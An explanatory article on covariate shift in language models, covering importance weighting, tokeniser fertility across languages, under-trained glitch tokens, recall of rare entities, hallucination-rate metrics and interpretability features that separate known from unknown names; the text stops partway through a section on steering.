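# Covariate Shift in Language Models: Unfamiliar Names, Idioms, Code, Jargon and Languages

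## What covariate shift means for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (units of text, often a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of those tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers train the model in two main phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus of web pages, papers, books and code. In post-training, it is trained further on instructions, preferences and tasks, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text.

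Covariate shift occurs when the inputs people give a model follow a different distribution from its training inputs, while the right output for each input stays the same. In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the formulation to Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. A general-purpose model installed in a hospital will probably encounter covariate shift on the first day, because hospital notes are full of abbreviations and clipped phrases that are scarce on the web, though the meaning of any given note hasn't changed.

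### The definitions

Write x for an input and y for its correct output. The joint distribution of the two splits into a pair of factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). The factor p(x) is how often each input turns up, and p(y|x) is how likely each output is to be the right one for that input. Covariate shift is the case where

p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), while p_test(y|x) = p_train(y|x).

"Test" here stands for whatever the model meets after training, whether a benchmark or a working day in a hospital.

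Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines label shift as a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays constant. In a flu epidemic, for example, more notes describe flu, but a flu note looks the same as before. By Bayes' rule, an ambiguous cough is then more likely to be flu, so p(y|x) changes as well. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use "label shift" for what others call concept shift, so readers have to check the formula to know which shift a paper means.

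For a language model, x can be all the preceding text and y the next token, or x can be the whole prompt and y the answer. The next-token reading is closer to how the model works, but it fits the definition badly. Each y becomes part of the next x, and the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Changing how common various documents are must therefore change some of those conditional probabilities. For example, novels and hospital charts tend to continue differently after the words "The patient was", so a move from novels to charts changes the correct prediction at that point. Hupkes and colleagues accordingly note that language modelling can produce what they call full shift, in which the distribution of x and the distribution of y given x both change. The difficulty shrinks as the context grows, because a page of preceding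 chart leaves little doubt about the kind of document. It mostly goes away with prompts and answers, because what an abbreviation stands for in a particular note does not depend on how many such notes exist.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, clinical notes make up 0.01% of a model's training text and 50% of its use, and the model's error rate is 2% on general text and 60% on notes.

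| | Clinical notes | General text | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 60% | 2% | |
| Share of training text | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.006% |
| Share of use | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| Weight, p_test(x)/p_train(x) | 5,000 | 0.5 | |

The average error rises from about 2% to 31% only because the mix of text has changed. The correct answers are the same, and so is the model's error rate on each kind of text. This rise would be hard to predict from the training average, which is 2.006% and would have been 1.9998% if the model had made no errors on clinical notes.

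The same arithmetic applies to training. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, write the pretraining objective as an average over contexts:

loss = E over x from p_train of E over y from p(y|x) of [ −log q(y|x) ],

where q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the true next token. Each context counts in proportion to its frequency. Text that makes up one ten-thousandth of the corpus has one ten-thousandth of the say in the quantity that training minimises, so a model can score very well overall with its predictions on that text still poor.

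### Importance weights, and where they stop working

The textbook correction is to multiply the loss on each training example by the importance weight w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x). For the clinical notes this is 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000; for general text it is 0.5/0.9999, or about a half. Apply the weights to the training errors and the true figure comes back:

0.0001 × 5,000 × 60% + 0.9999 × 0.50005 × 2% = 30% + 1% = 31%.

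The training frequencies cancel, so the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss under the test distribution, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains. A developer who trained on the weighted loss would therefore be optimizing the model for use in the hospital.

A weight of 5,000 is risky to rely on, however. A million training documents would include only a hundred clinical notes, and those hundred would carry half the total weight. One badly transcribed note would count for as much as ten thousand ordinary documents. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes this failure, in which a few examples dominate and the predictions have high variance. A common compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, 5,000 becomes about 71. This makes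 the estimate more stable, but the weights no longer correspond exactly to the target distribution.

Milder shifts have much smaller density ratios. *COFT* (2026), a study of fairness in model reasoning, used a method that calibrates its outputs on one set of prompts so that a statistical guarantee holds 90% of the time. Relative to that set, the estimated maximum density ratio was 1.3 for prompts in a different style and 1.4 for prompts on a different topic. The lower limit on coverage, or how often the guarantee holds, is 1 − ρα, where ρ is the maximum ratio and α is the permitted failure rate, here 0.1. This gives limits of 87% and 86%, and measured coverage was 88% and 87%. With a ratio of 5,000, the limit is far below zero, so the formula guarantees nothing.

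Now suppose the training corpus contained no clinical notes. The weight for a note is undefined because its denominator is zero, and there is no training note to apply it to. The weighted sum covers only general text and gives 1 × 0.5 × 2% = 1%, while the true error is still 31% if we keep the 60% figure, which is generous. The correction has made the estimate worse than the uncorrected 2%. The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives more than zero probability. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted objective equals the true risk when the training support covers the test support, and is always too low when any part of the test support lies outside the training support.

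Rare inputs appear in the training data, unlike inputs outside its support, so giving them more weight or adding more data of the same kind can help the model learn them. Saunshi and colleagues show that the best solution to the training objective matches the true next-word distribution for every context in the support of the corpus. Contexts outside the support contribute nothing to the loss, so the loss does not determine the model's predictions there.

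The prediction can still be right. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate red points from blue ones on a grid of four squares, using training data from only the two on the left. In one version of the task the reweighted classifier did well on all four squares, and in another it failed completely. Its success on the right depended on whether the rule it had learned on the left also happened to work there.

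Language models usually can apply what they learned to text they have never seen. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, point out that past a few tokens every context appears at most a handful of times in natural data. Almost any prompt of ordinary length would therefore fall outside the training distribution's support if support meant the exact strings seen in training. Zucchet and colleagues instead estimated how familiar a context was by taking a 13-billion-parameter model's internal representation at every position in 100,000 text sequences and counting how many others lay close by. Some contexts with few neighbours were still easy, in that a much smaller model agreed closely with the large one. These relied on copying from earlier in the same text, which works even on sequences the model has never seen. At a given level of familiarity,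 contexts with many plausible continuations were harder than contexts with few. Difficulty therefore depends on more than rarity, and "out-of-distribution" has to mean that an input has few or no similar examples in the training data, which is a matter of degree.

### Nobody outside can look up p_train(x)

The worked example took as given a figure of 0.01%, which no outsider could supply for most commercial models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Researchers may therefore present a benchmark as a test of unfamiliar material when nobody has checked that it is unfamiliar. Hupkes and colleagues call this "assumed shift".

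Researchers fall back on proxies, such as the model's own perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable it finds a text) or a subject's popularity online. They can check the popularity proxy for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data are public. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of that data and compared the counts with Wikipedia pageviews. The average rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the rarest entities it was 0.10, and for rare people and places it was practically zero.

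Some of that drop comes from the design. The sample consisted of the 200 rarest and the 200 most common entities of each type, and telling these two groups apart is easier than ranking entities within either one. Among the common entities alone, the correlation was only 0.41. Still, although pageviews can separate famous entities from obscure ones, they give almost no help in ranking the obscure ones, which is what a study of unfamiliar input needs them for.

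### Two training distributions

A language model's training data also differs between stages of training. Olmo 3 had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected data and a further stage for long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Post-training then used about 45 billion tokens (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026), which is less than 1% of the pretraining total.

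Post-training data also covers a narrower range than pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues chose theirs for mathematics, coding, instruction following, conversation and the use of software functions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the 2.1 million worked examples in the supervised stage. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 270,000 come from four mathematics collections. Pretraining data could easily include many documents similar to a nineteenth-century parish register, while the post-training tasks include none. A model might then continue such a register fluently but respond badly when asked to correct one. Any claim that an input is out-of-distribution should therefore specify which distribution.

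A shift relative to the post-training data alone can measurably worsen a model's answers. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, held the pretrained model fixed and varied the prompts used to tune it. They divided English WildChat prompts by date, type of user and location, tuned one model on each of two groups, and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to prompts from one of those groups. Across 192 such pairings, the model tuned on the other group lost 73% of comparisons on average. This is a loss rate, not a drop in accuracy, and it counts slightly worse and much worse answers alike. The shift may not be purely covariate, because the tuning answers came from several OpenAI models and so may have differed between groups along with the prompts.

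### When the meaning has moved

A new idiom or a new sense of a slang word may look like covariate shift but be concept shift, in which the input is familiar and its correct reading has changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word that once signalled a negative opinion and becomes slang for a positive one. A newly coined word is more naturally a covariate shift, since it has no earlier meaning to contradict.

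Whether a shift is covariate shift or concept shift can depend on how much x includes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Taken alone, the phrase has two correct labels. If the input also includes the product, each input has one correct label, so the concept shift becomes covariate shift, or no shift at all if both products appear in training. A language model often has this kind of context, because x includes everything earlier in the conversation. When a short message comes without context, a model whose training text ended before a new sense of a phrase arose has no basis for preferring that sense.

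### Zero-shot and few-shot

The prompt is part of x, so its contents change how unfamiliar the input is. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples of the task, while a few-shot prompt contains a small number. Any improvement from those examples is in-context learning, since the model's weights do not change. In research on multilingual models, however, "zero-shot" often means that researchers trained a model on labelled examples in English and then tested it in another language, regardless of what the prompt contained. Some studies also call a test zero-shot when the prompt includes a grammar, a glossary or the manual for a programming library, even though these give the model considerable help. Nor does the term mean that the task is new to the model. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, before post-training began.

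Tamang and colleagues say that language models have some resilience to mild covariate shift but can degrade abruptly under severe shift, especially in zero-shot use. The clinical example can't test this because it assumes a fixed 60% error rate on notes. Its average error therefore rises linearly with the share of notes, at 2% plus 58 percentage points times that share. Any abrupt degradation would have to come from how the error on a single input changes with its unfamiliarity. That error could rise steadily from 2% as the text becomes less familiar, or stay near 2% until the text is very unfamiliar and then jump.

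## How unfamiliar text is divided into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding (a learned list of numbers) for each token. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually from a smaller sample of text. Words common in the sample tend to get their own token, while the tokeniser splits rarer words into several tokens.

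### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Chemical Names Standardization using Neural Sequence to Sequence Model* (2019) sets out in a few steps. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbours in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want. Suppose the sample contains "the" ten times, "then" four times and "hen" three times:

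| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 17 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 14 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 4 | then |

To divide new text, the tokeniser applies the merges in the order it learned them. After these three merges, "then" is one token and "hen" is two, "he" and "n". "Tenth" uses only letters from the sample, but no merge applies to it, so it stays as five tokens. Modern tokenisers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can represent any input, at worst as a long string of single bytes.

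Real tokenisers also cut the text into chunks, roughly one per word, before merging anything, and no merge can cross a cut. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, traced the heavy splitting of Nepali to a cutting rule from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Most vowels in written Nepali are signs attached to consonants, and Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, classes those signs as marks rather than letters. The rule therefore cuts a Nepali word at every vowel sign.

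Tokenisers keep some words whole and split others into several pieces. One of OpenAI's tokenisers keeps the English word "think" whole. The tokeniser of PubMedBERT, a medical model, splits "abdominopelvic" into "abdom", "ino", "pe", "lv" and "ic", which breaks up "pelvic", according to *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023). *An Information Extraction Study* (2023) found that the tokeniser of BERT, an early Google language model, splits each word in a drug name into about four pieces on average. GPT-2's splitting rule breaks "nepālī", the Nepali word for the Nepali language, into at least six pieces.

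### Fertility and its costs

Fertility is the number of tokens divided by the number of words. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured it on the same sentences in English and 19 African languages, and compared the results with published accuracy scores for GPT-4o on tests of knowledge, inference and mathematics. These figures are for the tokeniser that GPT-4o shares with GPT-5:

| Language | Tokens per word | Words that fit in 128,000 tokens | GPT-4o accuracy |
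|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 105,108 | – |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 69,307 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 68,386 | 74.4% |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 46,565 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 14,272 | 59.3% |

Willison (2026) describes a test suggesting that GPT-6 uses the same tokeniser as the GPT-5 models, though OpenAI had not confirmed it.

High fertility reduces how much text fits in the model's context, the limited stretch of tokens it can process at once. It also increases the number of prediction steps. An Amharic word takes about seven times as many as an English word, and providers charge by the token. Somide uses this ratio to measure how many more tokens a language needs to express the same meaning. That probably overstates the difference for a language like Zulu, where one word can express what takes several words in English, so a translation has fewer words.

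Splitting can also weaken what a model learns about a word. Training adjusts the embedding of a whole-word token every time the word appears. PubMedBERT has no embedding for "abdominopelvic", only for pieces that also appear in other words, so later layers have to combine those pieces into a representation of the whole word. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this fragmentation among the reasons models retain rare names and low-resource languages poorly.

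However, later layers can often make up for a bad split. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* gives the example of "neuroradiography", which PubMedBERT's tokeniser splits into "neuroradi" and "ography". The word's nearest neighbours by embedding include "herniography", which has the same ending but concerns hernias. After the model has processed the whole word, they include "neuroradiologic" and "cerebroangiography", which concern the nervous system.

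Somide also found almost no relationship between fertility and accuracy. Wolof and Swahili have almost the same fertility, yet GPT-4o scores twice as high in Swahili. Across 15 languages, the correlation between accuracy and fertility relative to English was 0.04. The sample is small and Amharic is an extreme case, but the correlation wasn't significant without Amharic either. Somide attributes the differences in accuracy mainly to how much text in each language was in the training data. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

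### Token Activation Rate

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, did find a link between tokens and performance, using a different measure. They tested 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 sentences per pair, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. For each language and model they then calculated a Token Activation Rate (TAR):

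TAR = (number of different tokens in the tokenised sample) / (number of tokens in the vocabulary).

For Arabic, Qwen3-4B's tokeniser used 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens (a TAR of 1.63%). Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low TARs with nearly every model, and translation scores dropped for language pairs that included them.

Qian and Scherrer added the TARs of the source and target languages and correlated the sum with COMET scores, separately for each model. The correlations ranged from 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in chat mode, which was not statistically significant with 22 language pairs, to 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B. The models that write out reasoning before they answer wrote more of it when the target language had a low TAR. The extra reasoning was associated with better translations in only some of these models.

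TAR depends only on the tokeniser and the sample text. Despite its name, it does not measure activity inside the model, so a fully trained model and one with random weights would get the same figure. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp uses the same tokeniser in chat and reasoning modes, so its rates are the same in both, yet the correlation in reasoning mode was 0.47.

Qian and Scherrer use TAR as a stand-in for how much of each language was in the training data. In BLOOMZ, whose developers published the training mix, they found a rank correlation of 0.77 between TAR and training share across ten languages. There were large exceptions, though. Gujarati made up 0.07% of the training data and had a TAR of 2.30%, while Tamil made up 0.50% and had a TAR of only 1.73%. Portuguese had a higher TAR than English with about a sixth as much training data. Script and tokeniser design also affect TAR. For example, Italian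 text, unlike Khmer text, can use tokens that the tokeniser learned from other languages in the Latin alphabet.

Even a perfect stand-in would not show what causes the bad translations, because a language that is scarce in the data tends to get both few tokens in the vocabulary and few training examples, and either could be the cause. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that the correlation they found does not establish causation. They cite *The Token Tax* (2025) as linking high fertility to lower performance, but that paper, which compared accuracy with fertility for ten models, has the same problem.

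### Changing only the tokeniser

Training the same model several times with different tokenisers gives better evidence. Regmi and colleagues changed GPT-2's rule for splitting text so that vowel signs counted as part of a word, and Nepali fertility fell from 4.78 to 1.58. More Nepali text could not have achieved this, because under the old rule, raising the Nepali share of the tokeniser's sample from 5% to 95% changed fertility by only 1.7%.

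They then trained two models of 268 million parameters on the same number of tokens, one with each rule, and compared them in bits per byte. This measures much the same thing as perplexity but allows a fair comparison between tokenisers, and lower is better. The model with the new rule scored 4.43% lower on Nepali.

Most of that gain probably came from seeing more text, since the same number of tokens covers about three times as much Nepali under the new rule. A third model kept the old rule but trained longer to cover the same text. It closed about 86% of the gap, using 1.59 times as much compute. The remaining difference of 0.65% could be chance, since each model was trained only once. If so, the main harm from heavy splitting is that the same amount of training covers less of the language.

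Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment, with 123 models and 54 tokenisers. In the main comparison, they kept the model design, training text and token budget fixed. Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's sample made the model worse at predicting that language in all 31 cases, and the effect tended to be larger for languages with less training text. Tokenisation therefore causes some of the damage, but it is harder to say how much. The language of the text accounted for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte, but part of that comes from the unit itself, since a Thai character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

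Meister and colleagues tried two ways of giving scarce languages a larger share of the tokeniser's sample, but both made predictions in those languages worse. One likely reason is that a larger share creates more and longer tokens for a language, so each one appears less often in the same small amount of training text.

### Tokens that the model hardly saw

In the extreme case, a token is in the vocabulary but almost never appears in the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that GPT-2's tokeniser treats as a single token. It is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, later models that reuse this tokeniser but were trained on different text. BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as "TheNitrome", which is a token only because it was an intermediate step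 in building "TheNitromeFan", another username.

When a token is rare in the training data, training barely adjusts its embedding, so the rest of the network receives numbers it has not learned to interpret. The model can then produce garbled text or invent answers. Land and Bartolo looked for embeddings that seemed untouched by training, then prompted each model to repeat the corresponding tokens. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% chance when asked to repeat it. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained by this measure.

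Under-trained tokens appear to result largely from a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7, which uses essentially the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, had 178. This is covariate shift on a very small scale, since a string that is common in the tokeniser's training text can be nearly absent from the model's.

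Researchers soon found many more of these "glitch tokens". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 of them. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of similar behaviour in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In its own example, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly describes an icon library. Without the space, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts.

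Tang and colleagues use a much broader definition than Land and Bartolo. They count any token that a model fails to repeat or spell, or whose length in characters it gets wrong. These tokens make up 12% to 20% of the vocabulary in the ten models they tested. A model can fail to count the letters in a token it understands well, so these rates are weak evidence of how common under-training is.

Editing the embeddings of faulty tokens fixed 58% of them on average, and adding a small trained component to the model fixed 71%. Tang and colleagues fixed 85% without changing the model. They replaced each faulty token with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same text, choosing the sequence that the model handled best in tests. Dividing a string into more pieces improved the output here because the model had learned the pieces properly but not the whole string.

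Deleting the merge that creates a faulty token is a simpler approach, but it increased the total number of faulty tokens across the two models tested. Removing "rastructure", for instance, also prevented the tokeniser from building "Infrastructure". The replacement method avoids this problem and adds less than 0.1% to response time on average. However, developers must rebuild the list of replacements whenever the model's weights change, which takes up to about two hours on eight high-end chips.

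### Larger vocabularies and byte-level models

For whole languages, developers can build a larger vocabulary before training. Meta went from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4, with far more multilingual text. Somide found that the number of tokens per word in Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.3 times the English level in Llama 3.1 to 3.2 times in Llama 4. However, a large vocabulary does not guarantee efficient tokenization in every language. Gemma 4 has 262,000 tokens and does even better on Amharic, but it still uses almost nine times as many tokens per word for text in N'Ko, a West African script, as for English.

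Each new token needs its own embedding, and if the vocabulary can't grow, covering one language better leaves fewer tokens for others. Regmi and colleagues' repair therefore made English fertility 2.1% worse, although the repaired model still predicted English slightly better than the old one after the same number of training tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser already uses a rule that handles vowel signs correctly, but 63% of the most-downloaded text-generation models that Regmi and colleagues could classify on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still had the letters-only rule.

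Adding tokens to a finished model takes less compute than training a new one, but the new tokens start without useful embeddings. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, worked with 12 languages and added single tokens for characters that previously took several. The final internal state of Llama 3.2 1B was often similar for the original and shortened token sequences, which is encouraging but does not guarantee equally good answers.

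Developers can also drop the learned vocabulary and have the model process bytes or characters directly. Using bytes doesn't remove the gap in fertility. Regmi and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 bytes per Nepali word and 6 per English word, a ratio of 3, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4o's tokeniser. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) nevertheless describes byte-level and character-level models as eliminating the gap while making sequences longer. Byte-level models have no word fragments, so they avoid the problem of under-trained ones. In 2024, Land and Bartolo wrote that working on bytes typically made models much slower to run, and that special designs could make up for this but few developers had adopted them.

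## Names and entities the model barely knows

After the tokeniser splits a name, the model has to combine the pieces and retrieve facts about the entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, does this for films, songs, cities and basketball players. The models rely mostly on attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Given "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", heads in the early layers gather information from the title into the internal state at its last token, "Men". Heads in later layers then copy attributes of the film from that state to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Ferrando and colleagues located these steps by copying internal states from a prompt about a known entity into a prompt about an unknown one, then measuring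 how far the prediction shifted towards the known entity's answer.

The early heads can assemble a name that never appeared in training, but the later heads then have nothing to find.

### Frequency and recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" With four solved examples in the prompt, BLOOM-176B, an open model with public training data, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

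Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that named only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any question in a sample. This removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model already did badly on those.

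Larger models were only slightly better with rare names at the time. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia pageviews as a proxy for how often the models had seen each subject. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 19%. Even these scores probably overstate recall, since a model can often guess a person's nationality from the name. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that good accuracy on rare facts would take roughly a quadrillion parameters. That estimate goes far beyond the data and assumes that nothing but size changes, so it is better read as a sign of how slowly accuracy was improving with size alone.

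Models have improved greatly since 2022, but their recall of an entity still depends on their exposure to it in training. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 recent models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and organisations. A model got credit only for a correct, specific fact that it could not have guessed from the prompt. On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine-learning method, 40% recognised a working researcher and 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 9% recognised a person credited as an author on GPT-5's widely read system card. The choice of entity explained 56% of the variation in results, and the choice of model explained 9%.

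The system-card result fits what Kandpal and colleagues found about bare mentions. A long author list names people without stating facts about them, so copies of the list add little that a model could recall about any one person. This remains an interpretation because Li and Shi did not count training documents.

A name can also be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) sorted 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities into ten groups by pageviews on Polish Wikipedia. Bielik-11B, a model developed for Polish, answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed group and 68% for the most-viewed. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger multilingual model from China, reached only 16% on the most-viewed group. Pageviews rank obscure entities poorly, as Mozafari and colleagues found for Olmo 3, so the trend across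 all ten groups is more reliable than the difference between any two neighbouring groups with few pageviews.

### Not knowing, and not noticing

When a model lacks a fact, "I don't know" can still be a good response. Guessing is therefore a separate failure from ignorance, and a model can improve on either one without improving on the other.

Pretraining encourages guessing, because the model has to give some probability to a next word whether or not the corpus contained the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that the pretraining objective leads to a model that makes errors even when the training text contains none. The proof has to handle the case of a model that always outputs "I don't know", which makes no errors.

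The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures both failures with a set of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, says that models answer without search or other tools, and that its main index penalises a wrong answer relative to an abstention. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

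The denominator leaves out every correct answer. The rate is therefore the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers, which is different from the share of all its answers that were wrong. Two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, illustrate the difference:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
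| Model A | 70 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 26% |
| Model B | 30 | 28 | 42 | 40% | 48% |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of Model B but gives fewer wrong answers. A reader can trust Model A's answers more, although Model A is much worse at recognising the questions it can't answer.

When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon achieved wider factual coverage than earlier models, but its hallucination rate was still 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to the news site The Decoder.

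The leading models now differ widely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." that GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort. Its October 2026 article "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Comparisons with 2025 are rough because Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. Still, the fall from 88% to 11% or less within one company's models suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

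The questions in AA-Omniscience are hard, but not necessarily because the names are unfamiliar. A model may know a company well and lack one figure from its accounts. Invented names more cleanly test whether a model can recognize that an entity is unfamiliar. Li and Shi included some, and at most 2% of responses about invented people and tools earned credit. This confirms that the scoring works but reveals little about abstention, because a confident false biography and "unknown" both earn zero. Brzezinka's tests are more informative about abstention. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that abstained spontaneously, doing so for 73% of unknown names, while Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure entities.

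### Features that respond to familiar names

Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2's internal states for a signal that could separate known names from unknown ones. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break an internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other.

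The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", which the Beatles never recorded.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal state as it runs. When they turned up the unknown-entity feature, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the known-entity feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it otherwise declined to discuss. Steering with the unknown-entity feature also made the later attention heads draw less on the name, which would interfere with recall itself.

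The features were found in the pretrained model, but they also affected whether the chat model abstained. Post-training therefore seems to have connected abstention to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, an active circuit leads the model to say it lacks enough information. When a question concerns a well-known entity such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that circuit and the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin leaves the circuit active, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

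On this account, the model can also make up an answer when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person, because the familiarity features may still suppress the default abstention. A half-familiar name could therefore be riskier than a new one. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

A model can also contain a familiarity signal without using it. Brzezinka trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell real entities from invented ones using a model's internal state just before it begins to answer. The probe succeeded in all four model families, including Qwen3, whose largest model still confidently made up answers. In the Polish models, the probe's score also rose with an entity's popularity, apparently because of training on Polish text. Continued training on Polish raised the rank correlation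 between score and pageviews from 0.10 to 0.28 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Does the model use these features?

Steering shows that a feature can change behaviour when researchers strengthen it enough, but the feature may never become that strong without steering. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's entire internal state at that point, and a change that large could trigger computations that ordinary text never triggers.

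*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and first confirmed the original findings. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Strong steering raised the abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

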